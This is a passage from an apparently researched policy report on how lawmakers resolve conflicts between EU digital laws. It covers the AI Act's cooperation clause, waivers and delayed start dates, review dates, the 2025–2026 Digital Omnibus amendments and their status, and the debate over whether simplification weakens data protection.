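Article 77 of the amended AI Act requires the authorities that supervise AI to cooperate closely with those that protect fundamental rights, "with a view to ensuring the coherent application" of the laws, but each authority keeps its powers and independence. If an equality body wants a company to change a hiring tool and the AI authority considers the change unsafe, Article 77 gives neither authority the final decision.

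Lawmakers can avoid this problem by having one authority enforce both laws. The Commission already supervises very large platforms under the DSA, and the amendments also made it responsible for AI systems built into those platforms. It will start from the risk assessment the platform has prepared under the DSA. It is much less likely than two authorities to give a platform contradictory orders. The disadvantage is that no second authority would notice if the Commission were too lenient.

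### Waivers, delays and review dates

The methods so far require somebody to foresee the problem. Lawmakers can also let an authority waive a rule when an unexpected problem appears. In 2020 the US road safety regulator let Nuro deploy up to 5,000 driverless delivery vehicles without the mirrors and windscreens that federal standards required. Nobody rides in these vehicles, so nobody needed a windscreen to see the road. But the decision took more than a year, and the exemption covered only two years of production. Nuro also still needed permits from California, because a regulator can waive only its own rules.

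A delayed start date gives lawmakers time to fix a law before anyone has to obey it. Colorado postponed its first AI law and then replaced it before it took effect. The EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and many of the supervising authorities weren't ready. But a delay also postpones the law's protections. A company that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives companies more time to bring exempt systems to market.

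Review dates help find problems that appear only in practice, and Hacker's study recommends regular reviews. The effect of a review date depends on what happens if nobody acts. The Commission's power to apply the new equivalence clause lasts five years and then continues automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. But the EU's permission to scan messages for child abuse expired when lawmakers failed to agree in time. Automatic renewal avoids such gaps but lets a bad rule continue unnoticed.

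### How much does the Digital Omnibus repair?

The Digital Omnibus is the EU's attempt to repair digital laws it has already adopted. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 in two parts, one amending the AI Act and the other amending rules on data and cybersecurity, including the GDPR (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The AI part has been in force since 27 July.

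The data part is still pending. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations on a final text can start only after Parliament agrees its own. Two of Parliament's committees published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but Parliament does not appear to have agreed its position by early December.

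| Problem | Repair | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lacked a lawful way to test for some kinds of bias | Exception for special-category data | In force |
| The AI Act and machinery law covered the same machines | Machinery law takes over | In force, with new requirements due by August 2028 |
| Other product laws repeat AI Act duties | Equivalence clause | Commission has until August 2027 to apply it |
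| Developers are unsure when they may train AI on personal data | Clearer grounds in the GDPR | Pending |
| A trained model may contain sensitive data | Limited exception in the GDPR | Pending |
| One cyberattack requires several reports | Shared portals | Pending |

Only one of the fixes already in force, the exception for bias testing, removes something close to a strict conflict, and companies using it still need an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. The other fixes mostly reduce duplication.

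The Commission's proposed exception for sensitive data in models could matter more. A developer that finds such data in a model would have to remove it or, if that would take disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing or using it in its outputs. This would resolve part of the dispute over whether a person's data must be removed from a model, and it fits the evidence that methods for removing data from trained models are unreliable. But someone whose health data stays in a model would have to trust the developer's filter.

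The EU can change only its own laws, so even if both parts of the Omnibus pass in full, they will not help a company that receives an American order to keep chats that the GDPR requires it to delete.

*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the Omnibus's AI provisions are necessary because the EDPB deliberately left questions open. But it warns that the authorities that interpreted the GDPR very broadly will interpret the new exemptions very narrowly, which would make companies hesitate to use them.

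### Is "conflict" an excuse for weaker protection?

Many critics think the Commission is using simplification to weaken people's rights. Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that when the Commission presented the Omnibus to Parliament, almost all political groups warned against diluting protections to benefit large technology companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the member states want to make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. In *KI*, the campaign group noyb accuses them of considering a plan that puts AI companies' profits above fundamental rights.

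Some critics object even to the exception for bias testing. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members of Parliament responsible for the Omnibus, said the exception implied that AI needs fewer safeguards than other uses of data, according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. She thinks the GDPR would no longer treat all technologies alike. Her concern about the principle is fair, but Article 4a adds six conditions to those of the GDPR. Without some exception, a company may also be unable to find discrimination that the law forbids.

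The critics have a stronger case when an amendment resolves no conflict. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted to keep that duty (Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*). The Omnibus reduced it to taking measures to help staff learn about AI. Its preamble gives the burden on companies, particularly small ones, as the reason and mentions no other law that made the duty hard to fulfil. Easing that burden may be a good enough reason, but then lawmakers should defend the change as a reduction in protection they consider worthwhile.

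Supporters of reform reply that unclear rules also weaken protection. The Bertelsmann summary warns that contradictions make regulation less effective and let companies look for ways around the stricter rules. New York City's law on hiring software supports this, since its definitions are unclear and few audits have been published. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon argues that businesses and citizens need clear rules and dependable protections. But he thinks only a few provisions in the data part of the Omnibus simplify the law, and that a larger number would work against the Omnibus's stated aims.

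The reply is a reason to make rules clearer, but not to weaken them. Lawmakers can resolve a conflict in favour of either rule, including the stricter one. For instance, the DSA's ban on advertising based on sensitive profiles is stricter than the GDPR and is still clear.

Lawmakers could publish, with each amendment, the two provisions that conflict and an example of a company that cannot obey both. This would make it easier to tell amendments that resolve conflicts from those that weaken protections. A good impact assessment would contain that information, but *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a comprehensive assessment. A study by the European Trade Union Institute has since concluded that the proposal weakens workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR to find out what data the company holds about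 them and to defend their rights at work.
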